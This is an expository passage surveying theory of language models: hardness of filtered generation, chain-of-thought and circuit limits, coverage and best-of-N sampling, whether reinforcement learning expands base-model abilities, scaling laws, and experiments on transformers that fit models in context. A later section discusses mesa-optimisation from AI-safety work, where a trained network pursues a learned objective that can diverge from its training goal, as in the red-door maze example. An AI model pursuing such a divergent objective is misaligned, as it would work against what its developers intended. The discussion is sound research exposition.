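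Filtering can also make prediction hard. Suppose someone takes an efficient next-token model and keeps only the texts that pass a quick yes-or-no test. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, for some models and tests, no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the texts that remain, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. Even when the test is just whether a text ends in the word "love", *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) explains that finding the probability of that ending means summing over exponentially many texts. So next-token probabilities reflect the total weight of the possible futures, but it can still be hard to compute the probability of a particular kind of ending from them.

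Cao and Vempala also prove a positive result for short stretches of text. A test might read the next k tokens after a context and flag the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin α. Multiplying the probability of each flagged continuation by e^(−α) and rescaling would then improve the model. They prove that applying this correction to suitably chosen blocks of text lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k). A model whose loss can't be lowered that much must therefore pass the test, even if nobody has thought of it. In their procedure, a developer trains increasingly large networks and stops when the next size up improves the loss by less than a set amount. For a margin of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, this amount is 0.00025 nats per token.

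The theorem covers recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each network size. The required size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document, but the bound on running time grows faster than exponentially with k. With that much time, a network could find prime factors by trying all the possibilities, so the theorem doesn't contradict the factoring example. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer, which can't run longer on a difficult token.

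### Fixed depth and written steps

Computer scientists use threshold circuits to describe what a fixed number of layers can compute. Each gate in such a circuit adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the context length. Such circuits probably can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't show where any particular language model will fail.

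Writing out intermediate steps loosens the limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that the benefit depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only logarithmically with the input length, the transformer gains little. If it can grow polynomially, a slightly modified transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

Malach's universality theorem for linear predictors, in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, relies on writing out intermediate steps. A linear predictor can't compute "exactly one of x and y is 1" in one step, but it can in two. It first writes a token z that is 1 if x and y are both 1 and 0 otherwise, then answers 1 if x + y − 2z is at least 1. Each written token acts as one gate of a threshold circuit, so a linear predictor that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates.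 Any efficient program can be converted into such a circuit, and the number of gates grows polynomially with the program's running time. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, derives the theorem from the idea that efficiently computable functions can be built from simple functions that each depend on only a few inputs.

Malach proves that training can also find these predictors if the training data contain the intermediate tokens. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the model can learn each gate as a separate, easy linear problem. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. To learn parity from inputs and answers alone, standard gradient-based methods need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, but a linear predictor can learn it efficiently if the data also include about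 log n intermediate tokens. In an experiment on multiplying four-digit numbers, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention got 96.9% of the products exactly right after training on fully worked examples, while GPT-4 had scored 5.3% on the same task.

Ordinary text often leaves out intermediate steps. If a sentence in the training data goes straight from a large number to its prime factors, a model gets a lower loss by predicting the factors immediately. Putting probability on a written calculation at that point would raise the loss, even though the model might be unable to find the factors without one.

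## How low prediction loss turns into success at tasks

Training lowers a model's average loss on text, but most users care whether the model succeeds at tasks. Models with lower loss usually do better at tasks, but in Xie and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM answered more prompts correctly than a transformer with slightly lower loss.

### Equal loss, different results

Those two networks had different architectures, but Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found similar differences within a single architecture. They generated text from sources whose true probabilities they could compute, such as a random grammar, and trained transformers until the loss had almost reached the entropy, which meant that the predictions were close to perfect. The networks' accuracy on classification tasks still varied. It kept rising when training continued after the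 loss had levelled off. Larger networks did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Networks trained with an extra objective designed to hurt their performance on the later tasks did worse than normally trained networks with the same loss.

These were masked language models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. The researchers tested them by training a classifier on the networks' internal vectors, so the experiments concern what a network represents rather than what it would write. Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on the correct probabilities, and it did worse than one trained on a network's vectors, so the networks' usefulness for these tasks didn't come only from their predictions. They attribute the extra usefulness to gradient descent, which tends to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Among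 networks with equal loss, those in flatter regions did better on the tasks, but the proof that flatness produces useful features covers only a simplified language of matched brackets.

Researchers have since found similar gaps in next-token models. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a better next-token predictor didn't become a better model after further training. In one, the share of problems a model could solve in N attempts sometimes fell as pretraining continued. Chen and colleagues argue that success after pretraining depends on coverage, the probability that a model assigns to good responses.

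### Coverage and repeated sampling

The simplest way to benefit from coverage is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. For code, the score can be whether it passes its tests. If the model gives the only good response a probability of 0.001, that response has a 10% chance of appearing among 100 samples and a 63% chance of appearing among 1,000.

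Chen and colleagues define coverage by comparing the data's probability for a whole response, q(y | x), with the model's probability, p(y | x):

Cov_N = P[ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ≥ N ],

where x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from the data. Despite the name, lower values are better, because Cov_N is the probability of drawing a response that the model underrates by a factor of at least N. Suppose the data contain three responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. The model underrates the rarest response by a factor of 100 and has the others about right. Cov₅₀ is therefore 0.1 and Cov₂₀₀ is zero.

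This quantity governs best-of-N because if the model gives a response 1/N of its probability in the data, finding that response takes about N times as many samples. Chen and colleagues compare best-of-N with a source of good responses to some task. They prove that with a number of samples proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of that source's success rate by Cov_N, up to a constant factor. The training data can include incorrect responses. If a tenth of the responses in the data are correct and Cov_{N/10} is 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 10%. Cov_N is stricter than some tasks require because it concerns whole responses. When only the final answer to a mathematics problem counts, a model can succeed with reasoning that never occurs in the data.

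The KL divergence from the data to the model, which is the part of the loss due to the model's errors, is the average of log(q/p). Coverage describes how often that logarithm is large. A small divergence guarantees good coverage through the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1), for N greater than e.

The guarantee is useless for long responses because a response's divergence is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and guaranteeing a Cov_N of 0.1 from this bound would then require an N of almost 10^44. Chen and colleagues also prove that this growth with length is sometimes unavoidable. For one simple family of next-token predictors, any method that picks a member of the family after seeing n examples can end up with a divergence of at least H/(4n), where H is the response length.

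### Why training favours coverage

A model can still have good coverage when its KL divergence is huge. Suppose a coin lands heads 1% of the time, and someone estimates its bias from 50 tosses by maximum likelihood, choosing the bias that minimises the total log loss on those tosses. There is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that all 50 tosses are tails. The fitted model then gives heads a probability of zero, so its KL divergence is infinite. But it fails to cover only heads, which has a true probability of 0.01, so Cov_N is 0.01 for every N. With several hundred more tosses, the estimate is very likely to be more than half the true rate, which makes Cov₂ zero. Coverage is good in this example because an outcome common enough to affect it much is likely to appear in the sample.

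The same reasoning applies to whole responses. If a model has a Cov_N of 0.01 at N = 1,000, it gives about 100 of 10,000 training examples at most 1/1,000 of their true probability. Each of these adds at least ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats to its total loss compared with the true distribution, so together they add at least about 690 nats. Maximum likelihood would choose this model only if it made up the difference by giving the other examples more probability than the true distribution does. It can do this by fitting accidents of the sample, but the gain is limited because probabilities sum to one. Training can therefore rule out models with poor coverage using relatively few examples.

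This argument counts how often a model underrates a response by a factor of N, but not by how much more. The KL divergence also depends on the size of each error, so a few enormous errors can dominate it. Chen and colleagues call the resulting advantage the coverage principle: coverage improves with more data faster than cross-entropy does. Their main theorem has roughly the form

Cov_N ≲ (1/ln N) · (C_fine/n) + C_coarse/n,

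where n is the number of training examples. The two C terms measure how many distinguishable models the learner has to choose from, at a fine and at a coarse resolution. The length of the responses doesn't appear explicitly, and both terms shrink or stay the same as N grows. In one family of linear predictors, the main term depends on the total uncertainty of the tokens given what precedes them. This can be far smaller than the length, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict.

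The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The data contain good responses to the task with some minimum probability.
- The class of models contains one that matches the data distribution exactly.
- The prompts in later use come from the same distribution as those in training.
- Training finds the model with the maximum likelihood.

The last assumption matters in practice. Chen and colleagues prove that with ordinary gradient descent that passes over the data once, coverage can again worsen in proportion to length, even for linear predictors. Rescaling the gradients removes the problem. They suspect that Adam, the optimiser they used to train their own transformers, has a similar effect, but have not proved it.

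### When the loss improves and coverage gets worse

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on transformers that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight layers of four nodes between a start and a goal. In six layers, only one node led onward. In each of the other two, the model could choose between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node, so four paths reached the goal. The researchers trained the model on an equal mixture of three kinds of graph, then fine-tuned it on two of those kinds. In 90% of the fine-tuning graphs, the correct path used odd nodes in odd-numbered layers and even nodes in even-numbered ones. The remaining 10% followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but it was too hard for the model to extract.

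During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily. Cov_N improved at first and then worsened because the model began to underuse the rarer rule. The best checkpoint for repeated sampling came partway through training. For large N, Cov_N predicted success within N attempts better than the KL divergence did.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If the model can't tell which rule applies and gives the two paths a probability of 0.5 each, its average loss is 1 bit per graph. Giving 0.9 to the more common rule's path and 0.1 to the other lowers the loss to 0.47 bits. But the chance of drawing the correct path within eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 95.7%, because the chance is only 57% on graphs with the rarer rule.

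The experiment was designed to violate the theorem's assumption that some model in the class fits the data. Language models probably violate it too, but one artificial fine-tuning run can't show how often their coverage worsens as the loss falls. No one can measure Cov_N on web text either, because the text's true probabilities are unknown.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the number of layers between start and goal from 8 to 24. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed the same. They had designed the data to separate the two measures by making 94% of the graphs easy and the rest too hard to learn from the available examples.

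### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Coverage also matters for reinforcement learning, since the model has to generate the successful attempts itself. For mathematics and code, a program usually checks each response, and if no response is correct, there is nothing to reinforce. Researchers disagree about whether such training can give a model abilities its base model lacked or only makes existing ones more reliable.

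Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

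Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. Models trained by reinforcement learning were more accurate on the first attempt, but their base models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses seem to explain little of this, since the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it answered correctly.

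Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do. They also reported that base models gave high probability to the trained models' responses, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model did better than its base model at every number of attempts. This method, called distillation, gives the model solutions from the stronger model.

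*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a base model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when the researchers sampled 64 responses per problem. However, the paper also reports a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

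In a reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. Training typically samples eight responses to each problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and at that rate the model would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. Further training can therefore hardly raise pass@256 on that problem, but it still concentrates probability on fewer solutions. In their main run, continuing from the fifth pass over the data to the twentieth raised average accuracy on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

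Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more became unsolvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence of new abilities, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

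In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage by controlling how often models produced a particular film quotation before training rewarded them for it. A model that started at about 3.5% made little progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce the quotation reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never learned. The researchers report that models can learn behaviours with a negligible starting probability if the reward gives partial credit, for example for text that is close to the quotation. Such a reward provides information about the target even when every response is wrong, so the model doesn't have to find the whole answer by chance.

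*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested separately whether models could perform the steps of a solution and whether they could combine them. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 40718 into 07184 and then 37184. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the held-out problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then failed completely in two of the models. The third reached an average accuracy of 48%, and Qu found that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. Teaching one of the failed models 100 worked combinations raised its accuracy to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. The share of problems it solved at least once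 in 64 attempts (pass@64) also rose, from 18% to 48%, so reinforcement learning had done more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of a family of artificial programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in several stages. Gains were smaller for agents that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counted the problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the total from 243 to 251 out of 300, but made no difference on the purely mathematical problems, which the training had left out.

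Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A transformer gives every token some probability, so a base model can in principle produce any response. A response can be "beyond the base model" only in the sense that the model is unlikely to produce it within a certain number of samples. By that definition, the evidence supports neither extreme. Training that rewards only complete successes usually requires the model to succeed occasionally at the start, but it can make the model reliable even when those early successes are too rare to show up in a test. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most covered a narrow range of tasks, so they are weak evidence about what much longer training does to the largest models.

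Good coverage in the base model also doesn't guarantee success. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-N always samples from the base model, while reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes as it trains. A correct response that the base model sometimes gave can become too rare for training to find.

### Tasks and answers that are rare in text

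In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues tried to predict where language models would fail from the problem they are trained to solve, which depends on the prediction task, the text and the architecture. They predicted and found that models do worse when the correct answer is improbable, and also when the task is rare in text. For example, the cipher rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded it better than ciphers with rarer shifts, although the procedure is equally simple.

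When the researchers later tested o1, it improved on earlier models especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It still did worse when the correct answer was improbable.

A model that rarely gives an improbable correct answer may still assign it enough probability for repeated sampling to find it. Suppose a model has partly decoded a message, and two sentences fit what it has worked out equally well, but one is 100 times as probable in text. A Bayesian predictor gives the rarer sentence a probability of 1/101. If that sentence is correct, one sample will almost always be wrong, but 100 samples have a 63% chance of including it. Someone who can check answers could then pick it out, and reinforcement learning could make it more probable. McCoy and colleagues say their account makes language models more impressive in some ways,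 because it is remarkable that a statistical next-word predictor can decode rot-13 at all.

### Why the loss falls smoothly with size

Success at a task can appear suddenly as models grow, while the average loss falls along a smooth curve. The curve is close to a power law,

loss = minimum loss + c · size^(−α),

so each tenfold increase in size reduces the avoidable part of the loss by the same proportion. With α = 0.1, for example, 79% of it remains after each increase.

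Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain both patterns by supposing that prediction depends on a great many separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is used with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and that having it lowers the loss by the same amount each time. A network with the first n skills still has the avoidable loss from all the others:

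Σ k^−(1+α), summed over k > n, ≈ n^(−α)/α.

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, which gives the power law above. The network learns each skill abruptly, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly. On this account, the network can still fail at a task that depends on a rare skill while its loss steadily improves.

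The amount of data also limits which skills a network can learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model to repeated training on the same text and notes that repetition doesn't supply new rare skills. A larger network therefore gains less from repeated text than from fresh text.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. For real language models, they used gradients to group next-token predictions that seemed to depend on the same skill. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these groups roughly followed the power law needed to match the measured scaling.

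The model's predictions are less accurate for training time. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the avoidable loss after S training steps should be proportional to S^(−α/(1+α)), a slower decline than the one with size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the loss usually falls faster than this during training, although the prediction for size is accurate. It proposes alternatives, including one in which the two exponents are equal, but doesn't claim that this one fully describes scaling. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks gradually built up internal features before they suddenly mastered a task, so a skill that seems to appear all at once may have been developing for a long time.

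*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) suggests that the way networks store information may help explain how loss scales with size in large language models. A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause interference, since activating one feature also slightly activates others. Wider vectors reduce this interference. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. The paper shows that superposition can produce a power-law fall in loss with model size for a wide range of data structures.

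The two explanations differ in how much the curve depends on the training text. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the exponent comes from the frequencies of skills, so text with a different mix of skills should give a different curve. Superposition can produce a similar curve for many different frequencies, because the interference comes from the geometry of the vectors. Both explanations can be true, since a network may be limited both by the skills it has learned and by the space it has to represent them.

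## Experiments on small transformers: fitting a model to the prompt

Researchers who train a network on artificial data from a known source can compare it in detail with each method that would predict the data best. Several groups have used such data to test whether a small transformer, in one forward pass, fits a model to the examples in its context and predicts from that model.

### Mesa-optimisation

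This would be a case of mesa-optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term to discuss AI safety. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is itself an optimiser, and its mesa-objective is whatever it optimises. No programmer specifies the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the training objective. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. The agent might learn to head for red objects, and nobody would notice until it entered a maze with blue doors.

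The definition concerns a system's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't run an optimisation algorithm; its designer did the optimising. Similarly, a low loss is not evidence that a network optimises anything.

The experiments on small transformers test the narrower claim that a model has a mesa-objective, the squared error on the numbers in its context, and lowers it by gradient descent. Gradient descent starts with one set of coefficients and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms of this kind as optimisers, but gradient descent doesn't generate several candidates and choose among them, so evidence for it isn't evidence of search in the strict sense. A squared error on a prompt is also very different from the goals that worry safety researchers.

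### One attention layer as one gradient step

The best-known experiments are in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022). They used linear attention, which takes the raw match scores as attention weights instead of first applying softmax to make them sum to one.

Suppose the context is 1, 2, 4, and the model assumes that each number is w times the one before. The context then contains two examples, 1 followed by 2 and 2 followed by 4, and the squared error is

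L(w) = ½(2 − 1·w)² + ½(4 − 2·w)².

If w starts at 0, the gradient is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. One step with a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1, so the prediction for the number after 4 is 1 × 4 = 4.

A linear attention layer can produce the same prediction. The query is the current number, 4. Each example has its first number as the key and its second as the value. The layer multiplies each key by the query, uses the result to weight the value, adds up the examples and scales the total:

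0.1 × (2×1×4 + 4×2×4) = 0.1 × 40 = 4.

The two calculations agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a coefficient, then multiplies the current number by it. Attention multiplies by the current number first, so the network never computes the coefficient w = 1 separately. The same construction works for vectors, with dot products replacing multiplication. If w doesn't start at zero, each example's attention value is the error of the starting prediction for that example.

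One step doesn't fit the examples well. The least-squares coefficient, which minimises the squared error, is (2×1 + 4×2)/(1² + 2²) = 2, and it predicts 8. The next three gradient steps would predict 6, 7 and 7.5. A step size of 0.2 would give 8 in one step, but the sequence 1, 3, 9 needs a step size of 0.1.

### What networks trained on regression learn

Other researchers had shown that several transformer layers could perform one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs only one layer, so they could compare it directly with trained weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, each with ten examples generated by a new random linear rule. Each input was a list of ten numbers, and each output was a single number with no added noise.

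After training, the layer's loss matched that of one gradient step with the best fixed step size. Different algorithms can have equal losses, so the researchers ran further tests. They averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, after correcting for scale, and the loss stayed the same. When they used larger inputs than in training, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew in the same way. Gradient descent's error grew because its step size suited the original range. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, scaling down each update somewhat, the loss fell as it does over repeated gradient steps.

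Together these tests leave little doubt about the algorithm, but the architecture allowed few alternatives. A linear attention layer can only add a sum of products of a value, a key and a query to a prediction. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) reports that earlier work proved that one step of preconditioned gradient descent gives such a layer its lowest possible loss on linear regression. The experiment shows that training reaches a solution of this kind, but it does not show that a transformer that could implement more algorithms would learn the same one.

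Preconditioning rescales the gradient differently in different directions. Suppose one input is typically ten times as large as another. The error then curves 100 times as steeply along the first input's coefficient, and a step small enough for that coefficient hardly moves the other one. If the inputs in most prompts have the same covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together, a layer can store a correction based on Σ⁻¹ in its weights. Zhao explains that gradient descent with this correction may converge much faster than plain gradient descent on typical prompts.

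Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ at each step, where X holds the example inputs and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so the next step makes more even progress across directions. A network that applied the same layer twice matched two steps of GD++ almost perfectly. To match a network with five different layers, they had to tune a step size and a value of γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agreed closely, but averaging the trained weights with the weights that implement GD++ raised the loss, so the evidence that the network uses GD++ internally is weaker for the deeper network.

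In another experiment, a feed-forward network was placed before the attention layer, and the two were trained together to fit sine waves from a few points. The feed-forward network transformed the inputs into features, and attention then behaved like a gradient step on a linear model of those features. A linear model fitted to such features can therefore match some curved functions.

### From labelled examples to sequences

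A regression prompt labels its inputs and outputs, whereas ordinary text doesn't. In a second paper, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, which they revised in 2024, trained networks to predict the next item at every position of a sequence. Each item was a vector, produced from the previous one by

sₜ₊₁ = W·sₜ + noise.

The matrix W was a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Every sequence had a new W, so a network couldn't lower its loss much by memorizing one rule. The proposed mesa-objective at position t is the total squared error of a fitted matrix Φ on the steps so far:

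Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², summed over i = 1 to t − 1.

To fit a model to the prompt, a transformer first needs examples, each made up of an item and its predecessor. The construction requires both at the same position, but each position receives only its own item. The theory therefore predicts that an early layer will copy the previous item into the current position's residual stream, which von Oswald and colleagues call token binding. The first layer of an induction head does the same thing.

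Stacking gradient-step layers also causes a problem in a next-token model. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the fit at each earlier position uses fewer examples. A second layer would combine errors from these different fits, making the method biased and probably slower than ordinary gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by using the early layers to precondition the current input. They replace sₜ with an approximation to

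(Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ,

where the sum covers the example inputs. The term I/λ comes from a penalty on large coefficients, called regularisation. One gradient step then gives the regularised least-squares prediction. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, without the penalty, the squares of the example inputs add up to 5, and the preconditioned input is 4/5 = 0.8. With a step size of 1, the last layer computes 2×1×0.8 + 4×2×0.8 = 8, the least-squares answer.

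Linear attention can't divide 4 by 5, but it can approach the answer, 0.8, by repeated correction. If the current estimate is z, the next one is z + 0.1 × (4 − 5z). Starting from zero, the estimates are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. Each correction takes one layer, which performs it for every position at once. The method converges faster if each layer has its own step size and also uses the change made by the previous layer.

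The analysis led von Oswald and colleagues to design a new component, the mesa-layer, which solves the regularised least-squares problem exactly in one layer. At each position, it updates the previous position's inverse matrix instead of calculating a new one from scratch. As the regularisation penalty grows, the mesa-layer's output becomes proportional to that of linear attention. The mesa-layer can also help test whether ordinary transformers approximate least squares over many layers. If they do, a network with one mesa-layer should do at least as well with far fewer layers. The original version had to process positions one after another during training, but *MesaNet* (2025) introduces a version that processes them in parallel.

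### Inside the trained sequence models

Von Oswald and colleagues began with linear attention networks whose inputs already paired each item with its predecessor. A single layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly, including the best step size and starting coefficients. In a six-layer network, the trained weights were mostly made up of scaled identity matrices. The researchers wrote a compressed version with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200, and its loss matched the trained network's. The trained weights therefore have a simple structure, but the compressed formula is convoluted, and the researchers couldn't connect it exactly to their own construction.

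They therefore trained one set of probes to recover the next item from the activations and another to recover the preconditioned input. Both became more accurate with each layer and with longer contexts, as the theory predicts. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and the researchers didn't report changing the preconditioned input to see whether the prediction changed accordingly. The first set's improvement is also weak evidence by itself, because almost any network that builds its prediction gradually would show it.

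The researchers then repeated the analysis on standard transformers with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and unpaired inputs. The first layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous items, and a probe could recover the previous item from its output nearly perfectly. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, the probe could recover several past items. This fits the theory, since a network can compensate for the hidden part by joining enough recent observations into one longer vector. On nonlinear systems, early feed-forward layers learned features like those of the source, and later layers could fit a linear model to these features.

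To test whether softmax attention behaved like the linear attention in the theory, the researchers replaced one layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly affected the loss. Replacing the first layer increased the loss more, as expected, because copying a single item requires sharply focused attention.

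This is evidence against simple retrieval. A full induction head finds earlier items similar to the current one and averages whatever followed them. On the sequence 1, 2, 4, it could only predict a number between 2 and 4, whereas a fitted rule can predict 8. Retrieval also becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, because close matches become rare. In von Oswald and colleagues' comparison, its error per dimension rose, while the error of regularised least squares hardly changed.

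The loss of standard transformers also fell with context length almost exactly as the theoretical method predicted. Three-layer transformers matched three steps of the method, and seven-layer transformers matched seven. The method was tuned to predict the sequences as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers, so the agreement isn't just curve fitting. Still, the method had adjustable parameters, and the comparison covers only average loss, not individual predictions. A network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer performed best, and deeper standard transformers approached its performance.

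### Learning regression from sequence training

The same networks had trained only on sequences in which each item was generated from the one before, but they could also use examples of a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them regression problems written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where the same hidden matrix mapped each x to its y. The networks' error fell as the number of examples grew.

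The networks' first layer binds every item to the one before it, so it correctly pairs x₁ with y₁ but also pairs y₁ with x₂, which are unrelated. A prompt with n examples therefore produces n correct pairs and n − 1 false ones. As the number of examples grew, the networks' error first rose and then fell. Researchers have also seen this pattern, called early ascent, in large language models. When von Oswald and colleagues ran ordinary least squares on the same mixture of correct and false pairs, its error followed a similar curve.

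Training a single separator token to stand between examples, with the rest of the network unchanged, considerably improved performance. The networks could also learn a second regression task after a first one in the same prompt. These results support the theory more strongly than low loss on the training task does, because the proposed algorithm explains both what the networks can do on new data and the errors they make.

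### Limits of the evidence

These experiments do not settle whether large language models fit models to their prompts in a similar way, because the setup differs from language modelling. The items are continuous vectors instead of words, and the training loss is squared error instead of log loss. The data also come from simple systems that least squares can learn, so any network that predicts them well will resemble least squares to some extent. Von Oswald and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether mesa-optimisation occurs outside such controlled settings. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that other research linking in-context learning to gradient descent in standard transformers has mostly used prompts of input-output pairs.

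The researchers also supplied the objective, L(w), which nothing in a one-layer network calculates. They wrote down a squared error, worked out its gradient and found that the layer's output matched. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly. The layer meets this requirement only if carrying out an update rule counts as representing the objective the rule was derived from.

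As noted earlier, regularised least squares gives the same answer as a Bayesian predictor that assumes normally distributed noise and coefficients. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves say that the learned algorithm can be described as finding the most probable rule under a Bayesian prior. So if a deep network's outputs match regularised least squares, this supports the optimisation and Bayesian accounts equally.

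Shallow networks reveal more about how the computation works, because a one-layer network gives the prediction of a single gradient step instead of the Bayesian answer. Someone who favours the Bayesian account could still call this the closest approximation one layer can manage. The sequence experiments suggest another test because they use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of vectors. A Bayesian predictor that knew this could rule out most of the matrices that least squares considers. In two dimensions without noise, one observed step would leave only one rotation and one reflection. Von Oswald and colleagues compared their networks with least squares, so their results don't show whether the networks used this constraint.

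### When training reaches gradient descent

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied when training a single linear attention layer does find them. In their sequences, each step multiplies every coordinate of a vector by that coordinate's own complex number of absolute value 1, which preserves the coordinate's size. They assume that training proceeds in infinitely small steps and starts from weights with a simple diagonal pattern.

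Training then provably leads to exactly one step of gradient descent if the starting vectors satisfy a symmetry condition. The condition holds if their coordinates are independent, with an average of zero and finite moments. But the resulting optimiser can predict badly. If the starting coordinates follow a normal distribution, the ratio of the prediction to the true value averages only 1/5, however long the context is.

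The reason is that the layer has to use one step size for every sequence. In a long context, a layer with step size a predicts a·x² times the true value for a coordinate of size x, so the correct step size would be 1/x². Training minimises the average of x²(1 − a·x²)², and the minimum is at

a = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²),

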